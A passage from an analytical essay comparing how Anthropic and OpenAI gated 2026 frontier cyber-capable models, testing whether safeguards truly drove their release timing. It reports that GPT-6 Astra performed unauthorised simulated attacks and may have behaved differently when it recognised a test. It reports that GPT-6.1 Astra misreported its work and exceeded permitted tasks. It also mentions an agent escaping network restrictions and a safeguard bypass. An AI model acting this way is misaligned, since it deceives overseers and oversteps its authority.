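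On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that it had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had them either. A week later, 63 days after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had changed its position.

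The two June statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic's later *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and others tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch. The safeguards therefore existed on 2 June, and Anthropic was probably still waiting to see whether they worked. The 2 June post is misleading about when the safety work took place.

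Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to its Glasswing partners. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable. When they detect one about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that work on the classifiers determined the launch date. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic also launched with classifiers it knew were too broad, including one that diverted most biology and chemistry questions, so that it could release the model sooner. It would have had less reason to accept rough classifiers if something else had been delaying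 the launch.

However, Fable 5 was also a new model, and it cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. As with Sora Turbo, the safeguards and a cheaper model arrived together, and Anthropic may have been waiting for both. Anthropic was also short of computing power. Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day, but Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from monthly subscriptions after 22 June and restore it when it had "sufficient capacity".

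A shortage is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's decision in April. The company could have offered Mythos Preview to anyone willing to pay $25 and $125 per million tokens, and the price would have limited demand. Instead, it chose about 50 organisations based on the work they did.

### Three days on sale

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not immediately check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government's letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a method, reported by Amazon researchers, for bypassing Fable's safeguards. It objected that the software flaws found with this method were minor and that less capable public models could also find them.

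The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

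The cause of the 19-day suspension is unusually clear. Customers were using Fable 5 on the afternoon of 12 June, so the product worked and Anthropic had enough computing power to run it, and only the government's order stopped it. A safety concern prompted the order, but if Anthropic was right about the flaws, the suspension protected almost nobody.

### OpenAI's published threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for hacking ability. A "High" model can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A "Critical" model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, important systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023,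 before it previewed Sora and Voice Engine, but did not cite a crossed threshold as its reason for withholding either.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

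In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, making it the first model to reach that level. The company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened its protections, which it now judged sufficient. It declined to give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), but launched GPT-6 Astra two days later.

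On 3 September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro plans began to get it the next day (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got stricter filters, which OpenAI warned would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

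The launch came 27 days after the first notice, a much shorter wait than for any of the general releases of 2019 and 2024. OpenAI had not given an original launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the safeguards delayed it.

The written threshold still makes OpenAI's stated reason for the delay easier to check. OpenAI defined "Critical" before Astra existed, so it could not have shaped the definition to excuse this delay. It also followed the order the framework implies, tightening its controls when it suspected that Astra was Critical and releasing the model only after it judged the safeguards. But the framework is more precise about when precautions are necessary than about when they are enough. OpenAI's standard for release was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it decided for itself that they did.

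The July hack of Hugging Face also caused some of the delay. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks afterward, including some of Astra's, although Astra had not taken part in the hack. In August OpenAI attributed its slower pace to both the hack and the early evidence about Astra. Much of the work, such as isolating test systems from the internet, addressed both concerns, so either one alone would probably have caused much of the same delay.

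### What outside testers found

The British institute AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's full simulation of a network takeover, according to a blog post by the AI company WaveSpeed. This supports Anthropic's claim about the model's capability, which is one of its two stated reasons for restricting the model. Tests of the model's skill can't confirm the other reason, that Anthropic was waiting for safeguards.

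AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the results became public in late September. Astra carried out unauthorised simulated attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set of tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* added that AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

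OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model" at launch. In its own test of whether a model strays beyond its authorised targets, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Two days earlier, OpenAI had given 56% for Sol in what seems to be the same test. OpenAI also ran this test without its production safeguards, but the two sets of results rank the models in opposite orders. Both can be accurate because the tasks were different, but customers who had read only OpenAI's figures would have thought Astra much safer than its predecessor.

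Outside testing was therefore more useful for checking OpenAI's description of the model than for checking the reason for its delay. Neither test measured how well the product would behave with all its safeguards on, which was what OpenAI had to judge before launching.

### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

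This reason is specific, but outsiders can barely check it. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name. The definition of a Critical model doesn't help them check it either, because it covers what a model can do, not how honestly it reports on its work.

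If OpenAI's rule was that a new model must not behave worse than the one before, AISI's results make it unclear why GPT-6 Astra passed. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI relied on its own tests for both models, and those tests favoured GPT-6 Astra and counted against GPT-6.1.

Safety and product quality are hard to separate in this case, because an assistant that misreports its own work is both a risk and a poor product. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing difficult tasks, so OpenAI gave up an improvement that customers would have noticed.

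OpenAI probably didn't hold the model back for lack of computing capacity. It was already running GPT-6 Astra for paying customers, and it held back only the model that had done badly in the tests. At its developer conference that week, it upgraded the cheaper Sol model to GPT-6.1, as Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* later reported.

### Publicity, share sales and a bad summer

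GPT-2 met with suspicions of publicity-seeking, and the same suspicion applies to a company that announces a model able to hack better than almost anyone. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, reported that some sceptics saw Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models as an effort to persuade the market, though the article itself found the split between a public and a restricted version reasonable. Anthropic may also have had investors in mind. *Anthropic disables Claude Fable 5 models over US export control order* (2026) reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share offering in May, between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5.

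Anthropic could answer the suspicion with evidence that OpenAI did not have in 2019. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and OpenBSD's maintainers had fixed it. For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. Once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them in April. Anthropic said that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Willison, who had looked back at the GPT-2 decision in 2024, thought the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

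OpenAI promoted Astra heavily at its launch. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's long-standing goal of building systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.) OpenAI said it published the August notice for transparency. It did not prolong any publicity from the notice by keeping the model scarce, since it promised Astra to all paying subscribers less than a month later.

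Publicity is an even worse explanation for the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the decision produced headlines about a deceptive model the day before OpenAI's conference. Pressure after the summer's incidents is a more plausible explanation. An experimental OpenAI model had gained access to an Australian health database, and the company had just halted training and other work involving tools on its most capable models after an agent got past its network restrictions. If a customer's agent had exceeded its instructions that autumn, it would have embarrassed OpenAI far more than usual. Fear of bad press and concern for customers would again have led to the same decision, and better-written thresholds would not help outsiders tell which motive was behind it.

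### Where the models stood in December 2026

By December anyone could pay to use models from this class, with filters, but Anthropic never put Mythos Preview itself on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved its partners to Mythos 5 and then to Mythos 5.1, which was still limited to vetted partners when Fable 5.1 went on general sale in September. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded programme, with three levels of access, that lets security professionals apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks.

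In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to paying ChatGPT users and developers, rather than bringing back GPT-6.1 Astra under that name. Both new models are rated Critical for hacking, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), and OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. In September a Critical rating had come with a special announcement and had delayed parts of the work by weeks. By November the rating also applied to Sol, the cheaper model, which OpenAI recommends for everyday work. Astra's price for developers had fallen by 20%.

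### How these cases differ from 2019 and 2024

The table compares what each company withheld, what it had said beforehand about the conditions for release, and what people outside could verify.

| Capability | What the developer withheld | Condition stated beforehand | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Weights of the full model | None at first, only a promise to discuss the decision again in six months | Published research, and copies that others had trained |
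| Voice Engine | Cloning from a customer's recording | A consent check and a list of barred voices, with no standard for either | The consent check, but not the list |
| Sora | The whole product | A list of safeguards, with no standard | The safeguards in the launched product |
| Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-4o's speech | A "high safety and reliability bar", with no level | The launched product and OpenAI's own scores |
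| Mythos Preview | The whole model, except from approved defenders | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs, with no standard | Flaws that software makers had fixed, and AISI's test of its skill |
| GPT-6 Astra | The whole model, then its strongest hacking functions | A published definition of Critical, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | AISI's tests, run without the safeguards |
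| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model | A safety bar with no published level | Almost nothing |

The main improvement since 2024 is in checking whether a model is as dangerous as its maker claims. In 2019 OpenAI had only samples and a worry about misuse. Anthropic could point to repaired software, and AISI could measure what both companies' models did. OpenAI's definition of Critical also commits it to treating any later model with the same abilities the same way, which it seems to have done with GPT-6.2.

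It is still hard to tell whether the safeguards determined the launch date, because neither company has published a schedule or set a measurable standard that its safeguards had to meet. The most access outsiders have had is through reviewers whom the company chooses. Anthropic removed some passages from its public risk report on Mythos Preview, and said it would show them to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. Those reviewers can judge how Anthropic assessed the risk, but they would need different records to find out which task was still unfinished on 2 June.
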